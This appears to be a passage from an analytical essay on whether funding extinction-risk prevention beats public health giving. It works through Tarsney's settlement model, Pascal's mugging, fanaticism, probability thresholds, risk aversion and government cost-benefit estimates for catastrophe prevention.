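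The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, about one in 7,800 a year, would narrowly meet the threshold for a settled galaxy, but the tournament experts' estimate of one in 1,300 and Ord's of one in 550 would not. These estimates are for the present century, though, while r applies to a period that starts a thousand years from now. Thornley points out in his summary of the paper that r could be constant after that date even if a time of perils comes and ends before it.

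Prevention also doesn't need billions of years to have the higher expected value. At the threshold, the most valuable moment comes about 22,000 years after settlement begins. By then, settlers would have reached roughly a million stars, with 300 trillion people living around them. The chance that no nullifying event had happened would be 5%. Almost all the expected gain comes within 74,000 years. Even at a rate of one nullifying event per 100,000 years, 99% of the gain comes within about a million years. Tarsney suggests that people who care about the far future should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions or trillions.

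### Slower settlement and falling risk

Thorstad's slower settlers, who lower the threshold to about a ninth, reach 8,000 times fewer stars in the same period. At the rate where Tarsney's two gifts tie, public health then does about 4,700 times as much good as prevention. (Thorstad says five hundred times, but the formula gives the larger number.)

But a constant r may be too pessimistic. In a comment on Thorstad's work, David Mathers argues that risk would fall steeply as colonies multiplied, to below one in 100,000 per century once about 60 colonies planned to expand further. He says that most dangers apart from AI threaten a single planet, and that nothing can reach distant colonies faster than light.

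In Tarsney's model, settlers reach 60 stars in less than 900 years. If the danger is 20% a century until then and one in 100,000 a century afterwards, civilisation has about a one-in-seven chance of surviving the dangerous period, and prevention does more than 100 million times as much good as public health. At Thorstad's speed, though, reaching 60 stars takes about 17,000 years, and civilisation has practically no chance of surviving that long at 20% a century. The speed of the first few dozen settlements therefore matters more than the speed of the rest.

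This calculation assumes that distance protects people, even from a hostile AI. Mathers is also sympathetic to Thorstad's view that we should at some point stop trusting these estimates if people keep finding ways they could be wildly wrong.

### Why uncertainty favours prevention

So far each result uses a single value of r, but nobody knows what r is. Suppose a donor thinks the rate of nullifying events is equally likely to be one per 100 years or one per 100,000 years. Expected value requires averaging the results at the two rates, not the rates themselves. In a settled galaxy, prevention does 33,200 times as much good as public health at the lower rate and almost no good by comparison at the higher rate, so on average it does about 16,600 times as much. Averaging the rates first would give about one event per 200 years, and at that rate prevention does about three millionths as much good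 as public health.

The average is so high because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. If r is high, a donor who chose prevention has given up one public health gift, but if r is low, they have done thousands or billions of times as much good as that gift would have.

Economists know this effect from discounting. A comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, a post about extinction risk, cites a paper by the climate economist Martin Weitzman showing that the lowest plausible rate determines the average discount rate over long periods. Survival is also evidence that the rate is low. If the donor's two rates start out equally likely and no nullifying event happens for 1,000 years, the odds become about 22,000 to one in favour of the lower rate. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, accepts that economists and philosophers discount the future for extinction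 risk but denies that this defeats longtermism.

A full calculation would need a probability for every possible value of every input. Tarsney thinks the extreme values would decide the result and that nobody could choose their probabilities with confidence. Instead he proposes minimum credences, on the grounds that anyone who went lower would be overconfident:

- At least one in 1,000 that humanity settles other stars.
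- At least one in 1,000, given settlement, that nullifying events happen no more than once per million years.
- At least one in 100, given settlement, that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light or faster.
- At least one in a million, given settlement, that stars support dense populations of happy simulated minds, which he takes from Bostrom's estimate of about 10^25 per star.

He gives all the remaining probability to unfavourable values, including an Earth-bound humanity and one nullifying event per 1,000 years. The result is a lower bound on how much good prevention does compared with public health:

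| Favourable possibilities included | Joint credence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 10^-3 | 0.000012 |
| Settlement and speed | 10^-5 | 0.000014 |
| Settlement and stability | 10^-6 | 47 |
| Settlement and dense populations | 10^-9 | 1,110 |
| Settlement, stability and dense populations | 10^-12 | 1.58 × 10^11 |
| All four | 10^-14 | 1.6 × 10^11 |

The last row has a joint credence a hundred times smaller than the row above it and adds only about 1% to the total. Nearly all the value therefore comes from a one-in-a-trillion chance of a stable galaxy with dense populations. Multiplying this by the 2 × 10^-14 chance that the gift makes any difference gives 2 × 10^-26, a probability so small that many people would refuse to act on it.

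On Tarsney's own figures, the dense populations should count for even more. If each star supports 10^25 healthy life-years a year, that is 10^21 times what the public health gift provides, but he uses 10^20 in his calculation. Correcting this would raise the lower bound to about 1.6 × 10^12.

### How far a sceptic has to go

One of the paper's referees rejected the minimum credences for speed and dense populations and suggested the right numbers could be as low as 10^-1000. That would make the values in the last two rows negligible, since no plausible number of future minds could offset it. Tarsney thinks such a low credence is overconfident, because these futures need only technology that looks feasible and motives we can understand. He admits that the evidence doesn't prove him right.

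Even at the referee's credence in settlement and stability, prevention is 47 times better than public health, assuming ordinary numbers of people around each star. Public health comes out ahead only if the joint credence in settlement and stability is below about one in 47 million.

A sceptic who also accepts Thorstad's slower settlement can more easily favour public health. At that speed, the lower bound from settlement and stability falls from 47 to 0.04, so public health does about 25 times as much good as prevention. Adding back a one-in-a-million credence in dense populations of simulated minds would raise the bound to about 140 million. If the risk reduction is as small as Tarsney assumes, a donor who expects slow settlement needs some credence in such populations to favour prevention. A reduction of about one in two trillion would be enough without it, and Greaves and MacAskill's estimate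 for health systems, one in 550 billion, is larger.

### Futures dense with suffering

Tarsney's lower bound counts the chance of an enormously good future but not the chance of an equally bad one. He says in a note that he assumes the average settled star has non-negative value if the dense and happy future doesn't come about. Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, who wrote a critique of an earlier draft, think this assumption needs defending. Settlers could take factory farms with them, or fill computers with minds that suffer.

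On Tarsney's values, a star full of suffering minds would be as bad as about 3 × 10^15 ordinary settled stars are good. If such a future has a credence of one in two million, half what he gives the happy version, the lower bound of 1.6 × 10^11 falls by half. If it has a credence of two in a million, the total becomes roughly minus 1.6 × 10^11, and preventing extinction does vast expected harm.

Friedman and colleagues think the good futures probably outweigh the bad ones, so they don't believe this changes the paper's conclusion. They also point out that the chance of terrible futures is a reason to try to make them less likely. But whether the answer is positive or negative now depends on the ratio between two tiny credences. Tarsney's method of setting cautious minimums can't settle that, because doing so also requires a maximum for the bad futures.

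Tarsney raises a related worry that a civilisation might last for millions of years but drift between good and bad conditions, so that its average value is close to zero. He doubts this because the good and bad would have to cancel almost exactly.

### Other patterns of risk

*How bad would human extinction be?* (Muñoz Morán, 2023), a Rethink Priorities report, extends this kind of model to 20 combinations of risk and growth. It covers cubic growth, growth that levels off, and risk that falls exponentially. It also covers several separate periods of high risk, which Muñoz Morán calls great filters. The time of perils is the special case with one filter.

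The value of reducing risk is finite in all 20 cases, even over an endless future, so no scenario overshadows the others by having infinite value. A scenario with a minuscule credence could still overshadow them if its finite value were large enough, although Muñoz Morán concludes that it won't. In Tarsney's tables, for example, every number is finite, and a future with a credence of one in a trillion supplies nearly all of his lower bound.

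A reduction in risk usually has to last a long time to have very large value, which may be unrealistic. Making the reduction last longer helps most when it would otherwise be brief.

This matters for the thousand years before Tarsney starts counting nullifying events. Friedman and colleagues object that a sceptic about long-term effects won't let him ignore such events during that time without an argument. His p is the change in humanity's chance of being alive at the end of the thousand years, so in principle it already includes the risks during that time. But most published estimates of a donation's effect cover only this century. If each of the following nine centuries has a 20% risk, only 13% of the added chance of survival is left when his model begins. A risk reduction of one in ten billion this century then gives a p of about one in 75 billion, which is a modest correction compared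 with the others.

They also note that some work fades without any dramatic event. Someone might teach a generation of leaders to avoid nuclear war, and their successors might forget the lessons. The forgetting shortens the period in which the work reduces risk, but if the lessons have already prevented a war that would have killed everyone, humanity is still alive.

Political reforms are more vulnerable, because a later government can repeal a good law, or pass the same law if the first attempt fails. Either event nullifies the difference the reform made. Tarsney therefore expects r to be higher for reforms than for human survival, which is a reason to prefer preventing extinction to improving institutions. Some institutions might be almost impossible to change once established, and reforming those early could have effects as lasting as survival, but nobody knows how to identify them in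 advance.

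## Whether a tiny chance of a vast good should decide

Many people who use expected value for ordinary choices would not allocate a million dollars on the basis of a chance of two in 10^26, like the one behind Tarsney's lower bound. Their refusal is natural, but it is hard to find a rule that justifies it without giving wrong answers in other cases.

### Pascal's mugging

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses, because the man is probably lying. But if there is a one in 1,000 chance that he will keep his word, a 2,000-fold return makes the deal worth taking. Whenever Pascal lowers his estimate of that chance, the mugger raises the offer. The mugger finally promises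 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Some arguments for preventing extinction look much the same. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, quotes Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10^52 lives. Bostrom says that even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 100 billion times as much as a billion lives. (His numbers actually give 10^30 lives, which is ten billion times more than that.)

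But the mugger picks the size of his promise after hearing Pascal's odds, and he has a motive to lie. Pascal can reasonably find the promise less believable the bigger it gets, just as Karnofsky trusts an estimate less the larger it is. The case for prevention relies on figures such as the number of stars in the galaxy, which nobody made up to persuade a donor. The catastrophe itself may not be unlikely, since even the superforecasters gave extinction a 1% chance by 2100. The tiny probability in the case for prevention is usually the chance that one donor's gift prevents the catastrophe.

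The hard case is a tiny probability that is well founded. Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^20 lives, and both figures are exactly right. The long shot saves 100 million lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody.

### A chain of attractive gambles

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives you a ticket on your deathbed for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and has a 99.9% chance of working. Then he offers 100 years at 99.8%, and so on. Every swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a thousandth, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

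There are only three ways to respond:

| Response | What it means | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | A sure good, however large, is worse than a tiny chance of some vast enough good | You end up with the devil's last ticket |
| Timidity | At some point you refuse a swap that barely lowers the probability, however much it adds | You pass up enormous gains to avoid a trivial risk |
| Non-transitivity | Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first | Your preferences can run in a circle |

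Other philosophers call recklessness "fanaticism". Beckstead and Thomas say little about non-transitivity, but the usual objection is that if you prefer each new ticket to the one before it, and the first ticket to the final one, the devil can charge you a penny for every swap, including the swap back to the first ticket, and then begin again.

Recklessness also implies that a gamble can be better than every result it could produce, which is stranger than the bad bargain itself. The St Petersburg gamble gives a one-in-two chance of two lives, a one-in-four chance of four, a one-in-eight chance of eight, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite and so exceeds every result it can produce. Someone with two independent gambles of this kind would want to swap the result of the first, whatever it was, for the second, even though the two gambles are equally good. Beckstead and Thomas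 show that the same problem affects every reckless theory that accepts the modest principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. Reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to every finite good, as in Pascal's original wager on heaven.

Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. Someone timid might say that this is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Now suppose the prize changes, so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. That is surely an improvement. After 1,000 such changes, each of which multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller by one, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves no one. If each change was an improvement, the timid judgement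 was wrong.

However, the devil's chain needs prizes with no upper limit, and real futures may have one. The largest future in Newberry's table has 10^45 lives, which is only 45 tenfold increases from one life. If each increase lowered the probability only as much as the devil's trades do, the probability would still be about 96% at the end. Getting from one sure life to the donor's long shot takes 20 tenfold increases, and each must cut the probability by about three quarters. A one-in-four chance of saving ten lives is better in expectation than saving one life for certain, but it is much easier to refuse than anything the devil offers. A donor can therefore turn down the long shot without refusing any trade as good as the devil's.

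### The case for fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) starts with a choice between two ways to spend $2,000. Bednets will certainly save a life, while research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, has a tiny chance of one day allowing infinitely many happy lives. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is one in 10^100.

Wilkinson admits that he finds the conclusion counterintuitive, but he doubts that intuition is reliable here. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are good reasons to distrust a feeling that small probabilities don't matter, but weaker reasons to trust arithmetic at probabilities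 like one in 10^100, which nobody has experience with.

His better arguments show what people give up when they reject fanaticism. Suppose a donor won't give up saving a million lives for certain in exchange for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of lives, but would give up saving one life for certain if such a chance could save enough people. If every number of lives in the second choice is multiplied by a million, the certain option saves a million lives and the donor's preference reverses, although the two choices have the same structure.

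The donor could avoid this by refusing the one-in-a-trillion chance however small the sure good was, even a moment's relief from a headache. But then there must be two almost equal probabilities, somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty, such that no good at the lower probability, however large, is better than a tiny good at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism.

 

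Reversing the preference seems less absurd than he suggests, because a reasonable attitude to risk can depend on how much is at stake. People may gamble with one life's worth of good but become cautious with a million lives' worth.

Wilkinson also argues that under many rules that avoid fanaticism, adding the same amount of value to every possible outcome can change which option is better. A donor would then need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived before choosing between bednets and an asteroid survey. Beckstead and Thomas similarly argue that timid people must sometimes deny that it is better to create a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, purely because of what might exist in other galaxies they can't affect.

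The broad principle behind this objection, that donors can ignore whatever they don't affect, does not hold in every case. Suppose a near galaxy and a far galaxy will each hold Z lives, where Z is the result of one St Petersburg gamble. Now suppose a separate coin toss changes these numbers. On heads, the near galaxy holds two lives and the far one holds 2Z. On tails, the numbers are reversed. Each galaxy still has a one-in-two chance of two lives, a one-in-four chance of four, and so on. If donors could judge each galaxy separately, the change would make nothing better or worse. Yet the total has risen from 2Z to 2Z + 2, two more lives whatever happens. Defenders of fanaticism can limit the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but it then looks less obvious.

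### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton has revived the idea, partly because people live only once and can't count on their luck averaging out. If probabilities below one in a million count as zero, the donor should save the one life for certain, but if the cutoff is one in a quadrillion, the donor should take the tiny chance of a vast good.

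Whether a chance seems small enough to ignore depends on how the donor describes the possibilities. Seasonal malaria medicine saves about one treated child in 570. A donor who considered the children one at a time and ignored every chance below one in 500 would conclude that the medicine saves nobody. Beckstead and Thomas point out that almost any outcome has a negligible probability if someone describes it in enough detail.

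They suggest a better version, which ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends except to break ties. This gives the right answer about malaria medicine. It still gives odd results near the threshold, where one life at a probability just above the threshold is at least as good as 10^80 lives at a probability just below it. And with a threshold of 0.00001, a donor should still give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of something vast enough.

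The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't defeat the case for the far future. The estimates in this field give her some support. A 1% chance of extinction this century is above any sensible threshold, and donors could ignore every scenario in which humanity settles space and still have a future of 100 trillion lives on Earth to protect. Only the chance that a particular gift saves humanity, such as the one in ten billion of the invented donation, is clearly small enough to ignore. A threshold therefore defeats the argument only if donors should apply it to the chance that their own gift makes the difference, rather than to the overall risk.

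### Limits on value

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to deny that value keeps growing without limit as more lives are saved. If no number of lives is worth more than a billion times as much as the first, the long shot is worth at most a thousandth of a life, and the donor should save the one life that is certain to be saved. The long shot is the better choice only if the limit is above a trillion times the value of the first life. For the invented donation, the limit must be above 2.5 trillion, which is also the break-even future population.

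A limit leads to extreme caution near the top. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that ten billion extra years of happy life would bring a person almost to the limit. A coin toss will give the person either those years or an hour of misery. The person can raise the prize to 10^80 years by accepting one more second of misery if they lose. With a low enough limit, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra years, and the person should refuse.

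A limit on value can also favor long shots. In another of their examples, people in a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. If the records are true, the world is so close to the limit that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may then be better to choose an action that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

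The view that the best world has the highest average welfare also limits how much value extra people can add. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe ten billion people with a welfare of 1. Someone can either raise them all to 2 or create any number of new people at 1.5. On this view, raising the existing people to 2 is better no matter how many new people could be created.

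But a true average includes everyone the choice doesn't affect, such as past people, animals and perhaps aliens. Suppose there are a quadrillion of them, with an average welfare of zero. Raising the welfare of ten billion people by one unit each adds ten billion units to the total, while creating seven billion people at 1.5 units each adds 10.5 billion. The population is about a quadrillion either way, so creating the new people also raises the average more. The limit matters again only when the new people are numerous compared with the quadrillion. Trillions of vertebrates are alive at any time, so someone who cares about the average may have to treat extinction much as someone who holds the total view does, though the result depends on how well the animals live.

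### Aversion to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule that lets people give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise, the value is

**r(p) × x**

where r is a function that describes a person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², the donor's one-in-a-trillion chance counts as one in 10^24, and the long shot is worth 0.0001 of a life. The sure life is clearly better. But a prize of more than 10^24 lives would reverse the result, so this kind of risk aversion only raises the price at which a person becomes reckless.

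Greaves and MacAskill think risk aversion strengthens the case for prevention, but the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that it can count against preventing extinction, because extinction may not be the worst outcome. Suppose survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth +100 and a 30% chance of leading to one worth −100, while extinction is worth zero. The expected value of survival is +40. Buchak's rule starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r:

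**−100 + (0.7² × 200) = −2**

Certain extinction would then be slightly better than certain survival.

No donor faces that choice, and small changes to the assumptions can give a different answer. If humanity already has a five-in-six chance of surviving, as Ord's estimate implies, raising that chance by one percentage point improves the risk-weighted value from −9.72 to −9.35. If the chance of the good future is 55% instead of 70%, the same increase lowers the value from −39.93 to −39.98. The effect changes from positive to negative when the chance of the good future falls below about 57%. With this weighting function, risk aversion counts against a small reduction in extinction risk only if terrible futures are nearly as likely as good ones.

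### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Tarsney proposes a rule based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Almost everyone agrees that choosing a dominated option is a mistake. Tarsney suggests that people may choose any option that isn't dominated.

A donor who cares about the total amount of value in the world doesn't know how much there is already, and that uncertainty changes which options dominate. If we leave it out, the rule looks far too permissive. For example, a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives doesn't dominate a 51% chance of saving ten, because the second option gives a slightly better chance of saving at least ten.

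To see why, consider any target for the total value of the universe. Saving one life for certain makes the difference in reaching that target only if the value of the rest of the universe falls short by less than one life. If the donor's uncertainty about that value covers a range of s lives, the chance of this is roughly one in s. The long shot makes the difference if it pays off and the shortfall is anything up to 10^20 lives, which is a much wider range. When the long shot's probability of success is above about one in s, it gives a better chance of reaching every target, so the donor must take it.

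This works only if the probability of extreme totals doesn't fall too fast as the totals grow. Tarsney thinks it doesn't, because nobody has reason to think one enormous total is vastly more likely than another that differs by a single life.

He tests the rule on a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. The gamble has positive expected value if the chance of saving them is above 25%. If the donor is 95% sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of a central figure, the rule makes the gamble mandatory above 25.2%. With 2,000 people to save instead of two, the gamble has positive expected value above 0.025%, but the rule makes it mandatory only above 0.3%. The rule is therefore almost as strict as maximising expected value in ordinary choices, but leaves the donor much more freedom when the chance of success is tiny.

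For a choice between saving one life for certain and trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, Tarsney takes a billion lives as a low estimate of the range, so the threshold is probably no higher than one in a billion. If the threshold is one in a billion, the donor may choose either the sure life or the one-in-a-trillion chance. If the range is above about a trillion lives, the donor must take the one-in-a-trillion chance. A range that large is easy to believe, since the visible universe alone has hundreds of billions of galaxies.

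The threshold rises in proportion to the sure good. In the case of the invented donation, the alternative is to save 250 lives, so prevention becomes mandatory if the range is above about 2.5 trillion lives and the future at stake is much larger than that range. With Tarsney's low figure for the effect of a million dollars, the range would have to be above about 12.5 quadrillion lives. He tentatively concludes that even someone who rejects fanaticism must probably give priority to preventing existential catastrophe when it has the higher expected value. But he says that other reasonable estimates could lead to the opposite conclusion.

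The rule rests on a principle that few people reject, which is a large advantage over thresholds and limits. But it makes the donor's duty depend on not knowing how much value distant galaxies hold. If an astronomer could tell the donor exactly how much, a long shot that had been required could become optional. This is uncomfortably close to needing to know how the ancient Egyptians lived. It is also unclear how the rule should work if the universe is infinite, though expected value has at least as much difficulty with that case.

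### The rules applied to one choice

The table applies each rule to the choice between one sure life and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^20:

| Rule | What the donor should choose | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Long shot | A prize below a trillion lives |
| Ignoring chances below one in a million | Sure life | A threshold below one in a trillion |
| Value limited to a billion lives' worth | Sure life | A limit above a trillion lives' worth |
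| Risk aversion with r(p) = p² | Sure life | A prize above 10^24 lives |
| Stochastic dominance, with a background range of a billion lives | Either | A range above about a trillion lives makes the long shot mandatory |

Every rule except expected value needs a number that nobody knows how to choose, and plausible choices fall on both sides of the line.

The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) argues that people can set formal decision theories aside without being irrational when they lead to paradox, as humans have done for most of history. That is a sensible response to the devil's last ticket, but it helps less with the invented donation, where someone still has to decide whether a future of 100 trillion lives is huge enough for these theories to fail.

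### Adding up many small contributions

Donating to prevent extinction may be no more fanatical than wearing a seat belt. People often act on tiny chances when many of them add up. A single vote almost never decides a national election, but a party would lose if all its supporters stayed at home. If a seat belt has a one-in-ten-million chance of saving your life on each trip, it has about a one-in-200 chance over 50,000 trips.

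Wilkinson uses a version of this reply against Monton. One person may not live long enough for a long shot to succeed, but countless people make moral choices, and if they all maximise expected value, some of their gambles will eventually succeed. With only one planet's population, though, that success may come too late. If all eight billion people each gave up saving one life for certain in exchange for an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast good, there would be a 99.2% chance that every gamble failed and eight billion people died for nothing. Even a trillion such gambles would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Wilkinson notes that the universe may contain infinitely many people making such choices, but that offers little reassurance to a donor who cares about this planet.

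Donations to prevent extinction are more like votes than lottery tickets, because they can all reduce the same risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 million spent on AI lowers the risk by one in 100 million. If returns didn't fall, $10 billion would lower it by one in 10,000, comparable to risks that people routinely pay to avoid. But their $250 billion programme for health systems would lower extinction risk by only one in 2.2 million. If the programme's only purpose were to prevent extinction, even a society that funded all of it would be acting on a tiny chance of success.

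A rule of ignoring tiny chances can give different answers for individuals and groups. Suppose 10,000 donors each have $1 million, and all of them ignore chances below one in a million. Each would refuse to fund the AI work, because one gift changes the odds by one in 100 million. Together they would fund it, because their $10 billion changes the odds by one in 10,000. The rule is a poor one for a shared problem, since it makes every donor refuse something they would all choose as a group. Expected value avoids this conflict because the 10,000 small effects add up to the large one.

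Using the group's probability raises another problem, because any chance looks substantial if the group is large enough. Someone funding positronium computers could claim to belong to the group of everyone who backs unlikely projects. It seems fair to count a group that will actually act together, such as a government setting a budget or donors who have agreed to fund a project jointly. If a donor's gift doesn't lead others to give, it changes the odds only by its own effect. Pooling also doesn't improve the exchange, because the group gives up 10,000 times as much for 10,000 times the chance. Its $10 billion would have saved 2.5 million people from malaria at the benchmark rate.

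### When prevention counts as a long shot

Tarsney suggests a rough way to measure how far a choice depends on extreme possibilities. Arrange each option's outcomes from worst to best, and cut off the same amount of probability, µ, from both ends. Then recalculate the expected values, and find the smallest cut, µ*, that changes which option is best. The measure is

**1 − 2µ***

A measure close to 1 means that a tiny cut from each end is enough to change which option is better. Suppose a donor can either save one person for certain or take a 40% chance of saving three. The gamble saves 1.2 lives in expectation, and it remains the better option until the donor cuts 20% from each end. Its measure is therefore 0.6, which makes it an ordinary risk. For the one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^20 lives, a cut of just under one in a trillion from each end is enough, so the measure is 0.999999999998.

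Near-ties can also score close to 1. If the chance of saving three people is 33.4%, the gamble is worth 1.002 lives, and a cut of 0.2% reverses the choice. This example scores 0.996, although nothing in it is improbable. Tarsney intends the measure only as a rough guide and doesn't say what score should worry anyone.

For the invented donation, if the future would hold exactly 100 trillion lives, malaria medicine is the better choice once we ignore chances below about one in ten billion. If 100 trillion is instead an average, from a one-in-1,000 chance of 100 quadrillion lives and otherwise almost none, a cutoff of about one in ten trillion is enough. The expected value is the same, but in the second case it depends on an outcome a thousand times less likely. On Tarsney's more pessimistic assumptions, a cutoff of one in 10^18 or less could reverse the choice. If a million dollars lowers the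 risk by one in ten million and a large settled future is likely, he thinks the cutoff might have to be one in 100 million or more.

The score also depends on how much money the chooser has. With 100 trillion lives at stake and Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI, prevention scores about 0.99999998 for a donor with $1 million and 0.99998 for a foundation with $1 billion. Both are long shots by this measure, but the foundation is a thousand times more likely to make a difference. A probability threshold of one in a million would rule out only the donor's gift.

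## The case for prevention when only people alive now count

The vast numbers in the expected-value argument come from counting people who don't exist yet. Someone who holds the person-affecting view leaves those people out, and so counts mainly the harm that extinction would do to the eight billion people now alive.

In the same 2003 essay in which he estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement, Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each existing life. He considered this a huge disaster, but one similar in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that people who count only those alive now should think prevention very important, but would need detailed calculations to choose between causes.

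Malaria kills 634,000 people a year, so it would take about 12,600 years to kill eight billion. A one-in-12,600 annual chance of extinction therefore causes as many expected deaths a year as malaria does. Compared with that chance, the superforecasters' estimate of one in 7,800 is somewhat higher, and the tournament experts' estimate is nearly ten times as high. But a donor also needs to know how much it costs to prevent a death from each cause.

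Bostrom added that if researchers learn to stop ageing, some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from the settlement of the galaxy. Survival would then be worth far more to them, but so would fast progress, because many would otherwise die of old age first. Safety and speed therefore compete on the person-affecting view, whereas safety nearly always matters more on the total view.

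### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations don't matter. They think the longtermist argument goes too far, since it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. They rely instead on the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

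They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, and his estimate of 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, they put the risk at 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. At that level of risk, an average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

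Their proposed programme includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The second figure rests on their judgement rather than a derivation. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that match our evidence about this one, and find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

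To turn lives into money, they use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation's range runs from about $7 million to $16.5 million, and Shulman and Thornley start with the bottom of it:

1. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
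2. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting at 7% a year lowers it to $646 billion.

The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if nobody else counts. Under the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

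The result depends on the risk being substantial. Under the cautious assumptions, the programme has to lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.06 percentage points to pay for itself, which is about a thirtieth of the 1.85% risk. If the risk were only 0.1%, the programme would have to remove more than 60% of it.

The pandemic measures also have a justification that doesn't depend on forecasting unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the annual risk is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

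Leaving out future people also changes which dangers matter most. Ord gives nuclear war only a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, because he expects humanity to recover from most wars. But if only people alive now count, a war that killed five billion of them would be more than half as bad as extinction. Refuges also become less important, because they would save few of today's people even if they allowed humanity to recover.

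### Why bednets are a harder test

A programme can pass this test and still be a poor choice for a donor. The American government's calculation counts only American lives and compares the cost with what Americans would pay for safety. The programme costs $400 billion and saves 181,500 American lives, which is $2.2 million per life. That is a good price by the standards of American road safety, but bednets save a life for $5,500. The government's calculation excludes the people bednets save because they live in other countries.

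If everyone counts equally, the programme looks much better, because it protects people everywhere. Lowering the risk of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. On Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of 0.5 percentage points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life, which is still about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets.

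To match bednets when eight billion lives are at stake, each dollar must lower the risk of extinction by

**1 ÷ (5,500 × 8 billion) = 1 in 44 trillion**

A donor's million dollars would therefore have to reduce the risk by one in 44 million, or a billion dollars by one in 44,000. If the catastrophe would kill only five billion people, the reduction must be 60% larger. The $400 billion programme would then have to lower the risk by about 1.45 percentage points, nearly four fifths of the total risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade.

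The average for the whole programme hides large differences between its parts. Measures against pandemics make up about 94% of the itemised costs, while work on AI costs at most $10 billion. At $10 billion, AI work alone would be more cost-effective than bednets if it lowered the risk by more than 0.036 percentage points, just over a third of the 0.1-point reduction assumed for the whole programme. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much of the reduction would come from AI work, but AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their estimate.

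The comparison leaves out some benefits of prevention, especially averting smaller pandemics. It also assumes that all lives saved count equally. If a child saved by a net gains 60 years and the average person would lose 40 to extinction, counting years instead of lives raises the required risk reduction by half.

### How much of its income a country should spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies the same kind of reasoning to AI and reaches much larger sums. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. He points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

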